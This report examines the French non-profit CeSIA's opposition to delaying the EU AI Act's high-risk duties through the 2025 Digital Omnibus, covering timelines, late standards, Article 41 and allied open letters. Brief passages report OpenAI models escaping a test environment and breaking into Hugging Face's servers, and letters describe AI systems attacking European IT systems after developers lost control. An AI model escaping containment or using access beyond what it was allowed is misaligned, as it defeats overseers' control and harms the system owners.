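# CeSIA's opposition to delaying the EU AI Act and to the Digital Omnibus

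## Which AI Act deadlines were in dispute, and who wanted to move them?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages over three years. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to postpone the Act's main rules on high-risk AI systems, which had not yet begun to apply, and to loosen several others. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit, publicly opposed the plan. In 2026 the EU adopted an amending law that postponed the high-risk duties but left the dates for general-purpose AI models unchanged.

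CeSIA works from Paris on large-scale risks from advanced AI. It dates its creation to March 2024 in its launch announcement but to May 2024 on a fundraising page, which names as its founder EffiSciences, a French association that had been training students in AI safety. At launch, its eight employees taught university courses, tested the filters meant to catch misuse of language models, advised YouTubers and journalists, and worked on policy. They contributed to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on those models. CeSIA's spring 2026 recruitment notice, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, gives the organisation's aim as replacing AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. The risks CeSIA works on fall mostly under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, whereas most of the dispute over dates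 concerned high-risk systems.

### Two sets of duties

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The Commission's first draft of the Act did not cover such models; the scholarly introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* links their inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm, providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

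The high-risk duties depend on a system's use rather than on the model behind it. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, policing or border control. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness before selling them. A maker of hospital equipment may therefore have high-risk duties even if it has never trained a large model. The general-purpose duties may apply to a laboratory that trains such a model, however its customers use it.

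The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) set the original timetable. The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or issue fines until 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

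### Why late standards became the argument

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, it requires providers to ensure "human oversight" but does not specify the tests or paperwork that would prove it. Harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply those details. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the law. Without a standard, the company must still meet the requirement, but it has to devise its own way of complying and defend it to an authority.

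The lack of standards was a bigger problem for some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied standards, or common specifications, that cover the AI requirements. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. Without either, the manufacturer has to find an outside assessor, and many member states had yet to designate any.

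The standards were well behind schedule. In a newsletter post, Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and difficulty reaching consensus. He thought adoption was unlikely before 2026. In July 2025, a reporter in the Commission's press room said the standards were expected in summer 2026, which would have left companies at most a few weeks before the August deadline.

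This is a serious argument about high-risk systems, but it applies poorly to general-purpose models, whose providers were waiting in 2025 for the Code of Practice, not harmonised standards. The Code was also late, and for about six weeks in the summer of 2025 people in the debate conflated the two delays.

### The campaign of 2025

The phrase "stop the clock" came from an earlier EU measure that postponed sustainability rules for companies. In a note of 2 June 2025, Poland, which then chaired the meetings of national ministers in the Council, passed on the idea of reusing it for technology law. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), as the note is titled, lists among stakeholders' ideas postponing a law's dates if tools such as standards are not available, and gives the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as examples.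 Those stakeholders were largely from business. The Polish presidency had held a round table in April with thirteen industry associations and alliances, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

Ministers discussed a delay in Luxembourg on 6 June. Czechia proposed postponing the deadlines by two years, according to the news service MLex (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said his country was "very open" to longer deadlines because of the missing standards, according to Table.Media (2025, *AI Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not rule out postponing parts of the law if standards and guidance were not ready.

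Poland's position was more qualified than its reputation as leader of the campaign suggests. Five days after the meeting, the deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were finished, and he warned against an unconditional pause. He included the rules for general-purpose models because governments could hardly apply them without the Code. Since no amendment could pass before August, he suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement that part of the law. A problem with any conditional delay also came up in the interview. Industry helps write the standards, so a deadline that waits for them gives companies a reason to write slowly. Bertuzzi understood that talk of delay within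 the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

On 26 June, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called on European leaders to halt the Act's implementation until all the missing elements were in place, as Stieffatre reported in *AI Act* for Agence Europe. The association cited legal certainty and the need to give companies a fair chance to comply. The duties for general-purpose AI models were due to apply five weeks later, and several of the association's members would be among the first companies covered.

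A week later, on 3 July, European companies asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues for a two-year postponement in an open letter with the subject line "Stop the Clock", the best-known document of the campaign. They wanted to delay both the general-purpose duties due the following month and the high-risk duties due in 2026. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) lists 46 executives as signatories. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has fifty names because it adds four associations and networks. The signatories included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, which mostly buy AI or put it into products, as well as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which train their own models.

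The signatories complained of unclear and overlapping rules and pointed out that the Code had still not appeared, but they did not attack the Act's principles. They wanted the two years for "further simplification" as well as for preparation. The request for simplification sets the letter apart from the Polish position, because it would give legislators time to change the rules themselves rather than only pause them until the tools are ready.

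The Commission answered the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters "there is no stop the clock", and also ruled out a grace period or a pause. The transcript, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), shows a narrower position than the flat refusal described in news reports. Regnier's reason was that Parliament and the Council had set the dates in law and the Commission had to enforce them. Within those limits, he said, the Commission could discuss when signatories would start to apply the voluntary Code, and it would present a simplification omnibus later in the year. Reporters asked twice about an interview in which Virkkunen had said she would decide on a delay the following month, depending on the standards. Regnier did not contradict her, and said only that the standards would be ready when they were ready.

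So the refusal held for the deadline that was weeks away, but the later deadlines could still change. The Code was published on 10 July, as King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ for the EU AI Act* (2025) recounts, and the general-purpose duties began to apply on schedule on 2 August. After that, the case for delaying those duties was much weaker. Opponents of any delay had also organised, among them the civil-society groups behind EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

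From then on the campaign was about high-risk systems. On 22 September a Commission director, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, which left room for a partial one, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reports that Virkkunen said at about the same time that she would rather keep the original dates, provided the standards were ready, while the Commission considered a stop-the-clock proposal for November or December. Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, supported a pause on 10 October. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, cited the late high-risk standards, and asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* what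 the point of the rules was if companies could not comply. Germany had made the argument about standards since June, and that autumn France joined it in seeking a delay for the high-risk rules alone.

In the Commission's consultation that autumn, several business representatives asked for a new timeline for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Small and medium-sized firms, however, asked mainly for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

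### What the Commission proposed

In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission took up the Polish idea of a conditional delay and added final dates. The high-risk duties would apply only after the Commission had formally decided that there was adequate support for compliance, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Listed uses would then have six more months, and regulated products twelve. The duties would apply on the final dates at the latest, even without a decision.

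| Duties | Date in the 2024 Act | Date proposed in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission enforcement of the general-purpose duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest |
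| High-risk systems, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The longest possible delay was thus sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products, less than the two years the companies had wanted. The effect would last longer for some systems, because under Article 111 of the Act the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The Commission kept that rule and specified that it covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the date may go on selling identical units afterwards. Every month of delay therefore adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030.

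The Commission also proposed changes unrelated to the late standards. Under the 2024 Act, a provider whose system is used in an area listed in Annex III may conclude that it is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but the provider must then register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this registration, which it called a disproportionate burden. The provider would still have to write down its reasoning and show it to an authority on request, but outsiders could no longer find out which companies had exempted themselves. The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that this change to training duties would save businesses about €223 million a year, more than the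 €68 million to €204 million from moving the high-risk dates. The Commission published no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

Part of the proposal would centralise supervision in the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The office would also become the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those in regulated products, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that these and related tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill with existing staff.

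The Commission's proposal left the dates for general-purpose AI models unchanged. It made two additions to Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, one covering only the high-risk chapter and the other covering the articles that amend older product laws. The closest it came to changing the general-purpose rules was an amendment to Article 56 that removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU through an implementing act. The duties on general-purpose models, including the extra ones for systemic risk, stayed in force, and the Commission could still begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

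## What did CeSIA object to, and do its arguments hold?

CeSIA's earliest known text opposing delay is *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simplifying the rules?"), an undated issue of its newsletter. The issue covers the Commission's Omnibus proposal, the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and the launch of the Genesis Mission, a US government computing programme, so it probably dates from late November or early December 2025. No CeSIA statement on "stop the clock" is known from June or July 2025, when the companies' letter and the Commission's refusal were in the news.

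In a few sentences, CeSIA objected that the proposal let AI providers judge themselves. It added that late standards did not justify a delay, since Article 41 of the Act let the Commission write provisional rules itself, and that the retreat set a dangerous precedent that would encourage further demands. The same issue mentions a separate public statement in which CeSIA denounced the postponement of the high-risk duties and the removal of some transparency provisions. CeSIA briefly discussed the Omnibus again in May 2026. In July it turned to the duties on general-purpose models, which the Omnibus had not postponed.

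The newsletter misleadingly introduces the proposal as a substantial easing of the rules on generative AI. The European Commission offered one concession specific to generative AI, which would give systems already on the market six more months to mark their output as artificial. Everything else CeSIA criticised concerned high-risk systems, many of which contain no generative model. One of CeSIA's examples of a postponed sector, civil aviation, is also a poor choice because the Act's high-risk requirements affect aircraft only indirectly, when the Commission takes them into account in writing aviation rules.

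### Self-exemption and the public register

CeSIA was wrong to write that providers "become" judges in their own case, because the 2024 Act had already given them that role. Article 6(3) let a company exempt its own system for narrow or preparatory tasks without asking any authority. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper by the trade association for Europe's digital industry, lists further grounds for exemption: the system improves on work a human has already done, detects patterns without influencing decisions, or otherwise has no material effect on the outcome. The Omnibus kept this test and removed only the public registration that Article 49(2) required. CeSIA's complaint was still sound, because the same sentence also named the missing registration.

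The Commission responded to worries about abuse of the exemption in a December 2025 presentation to member states, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It said authorities could ask for the provider's written reasoning, use Article 80 to override the exemption, and fine a company that had used it to get round the rules. Anyone who suspected such abuse could complain under Article 85. The Commission also said honest companies would benefit, because they would no longer risk a penalty merely for failing to register an exempt system.

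All these safeguards depend on somebody knowing that the system exists. An authority cannot ask for the file on a system it has never heard of, and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to complain about the classification of software that appears in no register. Sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals argued in *AI Omnibus* (2026), an appeal by the digital-rights network EDRi and others, that the change would weaken enforcement and save companies very little. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a letter in favour of delay, reported that only eight of the 27 member states had designated the bodies responsible for such checks. More would presumably exist by the end of 2027, but they too would find a public list useful. CeSIA's argument was the stronger one on this point, and legislators later kept the registration in a reduced form.

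### Could the Commission have written the missing rules itself?

CeSIA accused the Commission of repeating the providers' argument about late standards without mentioning Article 41, which covers common specifications. A recital in the Commission's proposal does mention common specifications, listing them both among the tools whose delay caused the problem and among those that could end the postponement early. This description is odd because the Commission adopts common specifications itself, and it did not explain why it had adopted none.

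The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists the conditions under which the Commission can write its own specifications. It must first have asked the European standards bodies for a standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. The EU's Official Journal must not yet list a standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to list one "within a reasonable period". The Commission then has to consult an advisory forum and submit the draft to a committee of member states. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as it would under a standard, while a company that uses its own method must show that it is at least as good. Once the standard is available, the Commission repeals the specifications that cover the same requirements.

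It is arguable whether the conditions were met in November 2025. The standards bodies had fallen behind the original schedule, but the Commission had issued a further request in 2025, and if that set a new deadline, they would have had to miss that one too for the conditions to be met. It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable period, which the Act does not define. DIGITALEUROPE cited a November 2025 estimate that only a few standards would be available by mid-2026 and that several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027. For the most delayed standards, the Commission could plausibly have found the condition met, and Article 41 allows specifications that cover only some of the requirements. However, under a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before it turns to common specifications, and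 complexity was one of the usual explanations.

Timing is a stronger objection to CeSIA's argument. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that Commission officials told EU lawmakers in October 2025 that they had neither the time nor the resources to write common specifications. When the Omnibus appeared, eight and a half months remained before the August 2026 deadline. Drafting, consultation and a committee vote would have taken much of that time, and DIGITALEUROPE says companies typically need at least twelve months to work a finished standard into their products. CeSIA's claim that Article 41 would have avoided any delay was therefore too strong by then.

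It works better as a criticism of what the Commission had failed to do earlier. In April 2025, fifteen months before the deadline, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. The lack of resources also seems slightly inconsistent with the Commission's plans for other laws. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), counts ten EU laws that already provided for common specifications and sixteen more to which the Commission wanted to add them as a simplification measure.

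The Swedish agency itself was wary of the specifications. It found the drafting procedure unclear and doubted that it would be as open as the process for making standards. It also warned of copyright disputes if the specifications drew on international standards, and wanted the Commission to use them only in exceptional cases. CeSIA did not discuss these drawbacks.

The Commission chose to prepare guidelines instead. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, citing documents seen by Euractiv, describes them as a non-binding stopgap. Guidelines can show a company what the Commission expects, but they do not create the presumption of compliance that common specifications would. They also would not help a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor, because Article 43 allows that only for manufacturers that apply standards or common specifications.

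Small companies had the best case for waiting. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance said that only 15 of the 45 standards had been published and that nearly half were unlikely to be ready even by August 2026. It argued that large companies could pay lawyers and compliance teams to work out their own approach, while smaller ones had to guess or stop developing. It asked for a delay until August 2027 or until six months after all the standards, guidance and test environments were in place, whichever came later, which would have left the final date open. The Commission pointed out that standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them. That is legally correct but does little to help a firm with no compliance department. Common specifications would have helped such a firm in much the same way as standards.

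DIGITALEUROPE took a less consistent position. It wanted the delay because compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities, but it also wanted to delete Article 41, arguing that a parallel route would discourage investment in standards. Without Article 41, the EU would have had little except another delay to offer companies the next time a standard was late.

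The French senators Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) distrusted the Omnibus, but after hearings in spring 2026 they concluded in *L’omnibus numérique européen* that the postponement had become necessary because companies lacked guidance and compliance tools. They asked whether it was also an admission of failure by the Commission, regretted the lack of an impact assessment, and warned against rushing to rewrite the rules under pressure from the large platforms. According to their report, France had already thought the timetable barely workable when the EU was negotiating the Act. By November 2025 some delay was probably unavoidable, partly because the Commission had not prepared a fallback.

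CeSIA was right that the delay would weaken people's protection in the meantime. The Commission told member states in the Council of the EU that no AI system legally counts as high-risk until the Act's chapter on high-risk systems applies. So until then, rights elsewhere in the Act that depend on this category have no practical effect, including the Article 86 right to an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of AI.

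### Did the delay invite further demands?

Industry groups did ask for more. On the day of the proposal, one group complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed the chance to raise the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A higher threshold would have exempted some models from the duties closest to CeSIA's own work. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to abolish registration for all high-risk systems, remove authorities' access to source code, and replace the Act's fundamental-rights assessments with companies' existing data-protection assessments.

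The same paper gives an example of the mechanism CeSIA feared. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed, in a separate health package, to move medical devices to the section of Annex I for products whose AI requirements come through product law rather than directly from the Act's high-risk rules. DIGITALEUROPE called this "a clear precedent" and asked for the same treatment for machinery, radio equipment and every other product in the annex. Legislators granted it for machinery, as EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* reports.

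It is harder to show that the delay caused these demands. DIGITALEUROPE had published its main recommendations in June 2025, before the Omnibus existed, and it cited the health package as its precedent, not the postponement. Other business groups were more easily satisfied. France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, thought the proposal was generally beneficial. It told Morin-Desailly and Daniel that its members had not particularly expected new measures beyond the delay and had already started working to comply with the 2024 Act. Reopening the law also let legislators tighten it. The May 2026 deal added a ban on AI systems that produce fake nude images of people.

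By June 2026 EDRi had come to the same view as CeSIA. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warned that the outcome would embolden lobbyists and set a precedent for the companion proposal on data law and for the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of its digital rules. This was a forecast by another opponent of the Omnibus, so it adds little evidence. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), written in September by a critic of the Act, is more informative. It complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic, that Brussels had only gained time, and that the overregulation remained. CeSIA was right to expect that a delay would not satisfy people who wanted a lighter law, although many of them would have kept asking for one even without the delay.

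### "Nearly two years" and the OpinionWay poll

In May 2026 CeSIA published a survey it had commissioned from the French pollster OpinionWay. The accompanying article, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI"), says that the Omnibus would push back the high-risk duties by "nearly two years". This overstates the delay. The European Parliament later adopted the Commission's final dates, which delay the duties by sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. The mistake may come from measuring both delays from August 2026, although the duties for products were not due until August 2027. CeSIA's first newsletter gives August 2026 as the only starting point, and Morin-Desailly and Daniel also overstate the delays, at 18 and 24 months.

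In the poll, 8% of respondents wanted to speed up the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Sixty-two percent thought AI should be "primarily oriented towards safety, rights and ethics", and 21% chose "performance and innovation". Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights. Large majorities also backed mandatory independent audits, incident reporting and stronger legal liability for AI providers.

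CeSIA's article does not give the sample size, the fieldwork dates or the full questions, so it is hard to judge how much the wording shaped the answers. It also does not account for half the responses to the question about pace. The figures show little support for acceleration, but CeSIA goes too far in saying that the issue unites everyone against acceleration, since only 42% chose a strong slowdown or a pause.

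CeSIA reported no poll question about the Omnibus. It presented the results as a rebuke to recent policy and mentioned the postponement in that context, but a respondent could want strict rules and still think companies should have the standards before the rules apply. The poll is better evidence of support for the kind of binding rules CeSIA wants than of opposition to the postponement.

### Aircraft and general-purpose models

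By July 2026 CeSIA had moved on from the dates to the content and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI. Its paper *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts") compares them with CS-25, the 1,389-page standard that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies to large aeroplanes. Under CS-25, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. EASA checks the manufacturer's evidence, and its pilots take part in the test flights.

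Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce their risks, but they do the assessment themselves, against thresholds of acceptable risk they set. CeSIA called these duties minimal, pointing out that the Act requires no independent evaluation of AI models, while even a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs third-party certification before sale in Europe.

The comparison shows how little outside checking the Act requires. It is less useful for deciding what the law should require instead, because aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from long experience with known components, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to calculate the chance that a new AI model will cause a disaster. CeSIA also blamed the light rules for the AI incidents that now happen daily, and cited the OpenAI models that had just escaped from a test environment and broken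 into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a certificate required before sale might well have come too late to prevent it.

CS-25 also gives some support to each side in the dispute over standards. It tells manufacturers in great detail what they have to demonstrate, which is what companies said they were missing for high-risk AI. But a public agency issues it, much as CeSIA thought the Commission should have issued specifications under Article 41.

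CeSIA also answered three complaints about European overregulation. One was that Europe is adopting AI too slowly. CeSIA replied that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology and that the Act imposes nothing on users and binds only a handful of leading providers. Its description of the Act is roughly true of the systemic-risk rules, but the Act also places duties on companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and on the many firms that build them.

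CeSIA disputed the claim that regulation caused Europe's lag, arguing that the AI Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out, that the Commission could not yet impose penalties on model providers, and that the rules apply equally to foreign companies. The timing shows that the Act did not cause the original gap, but it does not rule out older European laws as a cause. Equal rules can also burden small firms more, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had argued about the high-risk duties.

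Finally, CeSIA answered the fear that rules stifle innovation by arguing that aviation developed because of its safety standards. Its only evidence was the low number of crashes, which shows that the standards made flying safe but not that they helped the industry grow.

From 2 August 2026 the Commission would be able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, have the models evaluated, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. CeSIA doubted that the Commission would use these powers. In May CeSIA had pointed to the slow and weak penalties the Commission had imposed on online platforms. On 9 July it joined other organisations and researchers in an open letter asking the Commission's president to enforce the rules diligently.

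## Who campaigned alongside CeSIA?

The best evidence of a coalition around CeSIA is a letter of 9 July 2026 to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. CeSIA sent it with six European organisations, leading AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) who had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. The letter concerned the duties on general-purpose models, whose dates the Omnibus had not changed, and it did not oppose the delay. CeSIA does not name the six organisations, and says only that the letter asked Europe to diligently enforce the rules it had written.

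According to CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia, its director, Federico Faroldi, signed what appears to be the same letter, addressed to both von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen. The signatories, who included several MEPs, asked the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models with systemic risk. By CERNAI's description, the letter covered only the few most capable models and did not address the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all the others. CERNAI mentions coverage by the news outlet Euractiv but does not name the organisations either.

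CeSIA thought the EU's ability to apply its own laws, which it equated with sovereignty, depended on whether the Commission used these powers. It thought the same of the EU's influence over the race to build advanced AI, which it believed nobody could safely win.

### CeSIA's other joint letters

CeSIA's partners are easier to identify in a second letter, addressed to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that CeSIA had signed it with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper also signed, as did Russell and other researchers. These groups may also have been among the six in July, but this is unconfirmed.

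The signatories argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during 2026. They said the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in incidents where developers lost control of the AI. The Commission had already asked companies for information, and the signatories wanted it to be ready to go further by evaluating models, fining providers and taking models off the market.

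They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, such as their test results and the computing power they use. This would address CeSIA's criticism in July that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. The Commission would need specialist staff to do this, as well as the legal power to demand evidence. Finally, the signatories asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The European Council cannot enforce the AI Act, but national leaders can influence funding and diplomatic support for such plans.

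In 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a global call for "red lines", or limits that AI must not cross. It was CeSIA's best-documented joint appeal that year, but it did not concern the AI Act's timetable. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed. Goodfellow's signature is a little surprising because Google belongs to CCIA Europe, the trade association that wanted to halt the Act's implementation, though his signature does not commit Google.

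CeSIA continued this work by contributing to the part of a model treaty on advanced AI that covers worldwide prohibitions, such as those on autonomous cyberweapons and on helping anyone develop weapons of mass destruction. The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes Uuk's newsletter, published the treaty.

CeSIA's regular partners worked with it on the most capable models and on international limits, but CeSIA is not known to have signed any joint letter against postponing the high-risk duties. In its newsletter, CeSIA lists its statement against the Omnibus among its own work, alongside a roadmap for cooperation between middle powers that it wrote with Bengio.

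### The rights groups' campaign against delay

Digital-rights and consumer organisations ran the main campaign against the delay. On 9 July 2025, exactly a year before CeSIA's letter to von der Leyen, they published an open letter to the Commission. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) names four drafters: the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, the consumer organisation BEUC, EDRi, and ECNL itself, which works on the law governing civil society. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) lists 52 signatories, of which nine are individuals and 43 are organisations, including Amnesty International and The Future Society but not CeSIA.

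EDRi's letter came five days after the Commission had publicly refused a pause, but the planned simplification package could still reopen the law. The letter pointed to the first omnibus, which critics had accused of weakening environmental safeguards, and asked the Commission to stop deregulating digital technology and focus on enforcing existing laws. It defended the whole AI Act, including its prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose AI due to apply the following month.

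They argued that industry was mainly responsible for the delay in standards that it was complaining about. CeSIA later accused the Commission of ignoring its power to write temporary rules. The two criticisms are compatible, because companies could have slowed the work while the Commission neglected to prepare an alternative.

The evidence that industry influenced the standards is stronger than the evidence that it delayed them. A later letter, epicenter.works' *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, cites a January 2025 investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory into how large technology companies were shaping AI standards. But companies can shape a standard without delaying it. Of the causes Adam Leon Smith had given for the delay, only the difficulty of reaching consensus could be even partly due to the companies on the committees, and honest disagreement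 could also explain it.

Even if large companies were at fault, a small firm with no seat on a committee would still lack the standard. The argument is therefore strongest against an open-ended delay, which would let those writing the standards influence their own deadline. It is weaker against a short, fixed extension, and the final dates in the Commission's later proposal removed much of the incentive to stall.

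Epicenter.works, a digital-rights group based in Vienna, sent its letter to Virkkunen and the EU's heads of state and government. The signatories complained that member states had not passed the national laws needed to put the Act into practice, and warned that without them it would be impossible to prevent or remedy harm effectively. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had cited a similar problem, the shortage of national authorities, to argue for more time, whereas the rights groups used it to press governments to catch up.

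### The letters of 2026

By spring 2026 the rights groups were trying to change a proposal that Parliament and the Council were already negotiating. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called the legislative procedure flawed and opposed two changes in particular: ending the registration of systems that companies had exempted from the high-risk rules, and weakening the powers of public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Some of these bodies had also objected. The signatories cited a joint statement on the Omnibus by Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions.

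Signatories included the digital-rights groups La Quadrature du Net in France and the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland. Groups with broader interests also signed, including Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, which campaigns for open government, and Italiani Senza Cittadinanza, which campaigns for the children of immigrants to get Italian citizenship. The Act matters to such groups because of what authorities and employers may do with fairly ordinary software. CeSIA is not known to have signed this letter or the appeal against the Omnibus that EDRi and others had published with sixty signatories.

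Doctors and hospitals also objected. In March, CPME, which represents European doctors, and the hospital federation HOPE published an open letter calling for safe, transparent and accountable AI in medical devices. HOPE (2026) followed on 8 April with a joint letter on the regulated products in Annex I of the Act, including medical devices and toys. Industry was then asking legislators to remove such products from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

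The April letter cites two official documents that make this request harder to justify. One is a paper by the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, two bodies of national representatives, on how the medical-device laws and the AI Act work together. The other is the EU's new toy safety law, which has a recital that treats toys as high-risk under the AI Act if they use AI as a safety component and need assessment by an outside body. The EU had therefore already begun to fit these product laws together with the AI Act. Applying both could still be expensive for manufacturers, as industry complained.

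### Fundamental rights and catastrophic risk

The rights groups worried most about discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions, which the postponed high-risk rules address. CeSIA and its partners worried most about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control, which fall under the systemic-risk duties. The postponement therefore affected the rights groups' concerns much more, which probably explains why they wrote most of the letters against it.

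The two camps had already come into contact in 2025, over the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In March, Benifei (2025) and other legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen about the draft Code. Under the Act, a model's capabilities determine whether its provider has additional duties. The negotiators argued that a provider with these duties must assess all the systemic risks the model poses to society, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. In the draft, capabilities also appeared to determine which risks the provider had to assess, so a provider might examine only the dangers that come from exceptional capabilities. The negotiators told Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not protect society against the full range of these risks.

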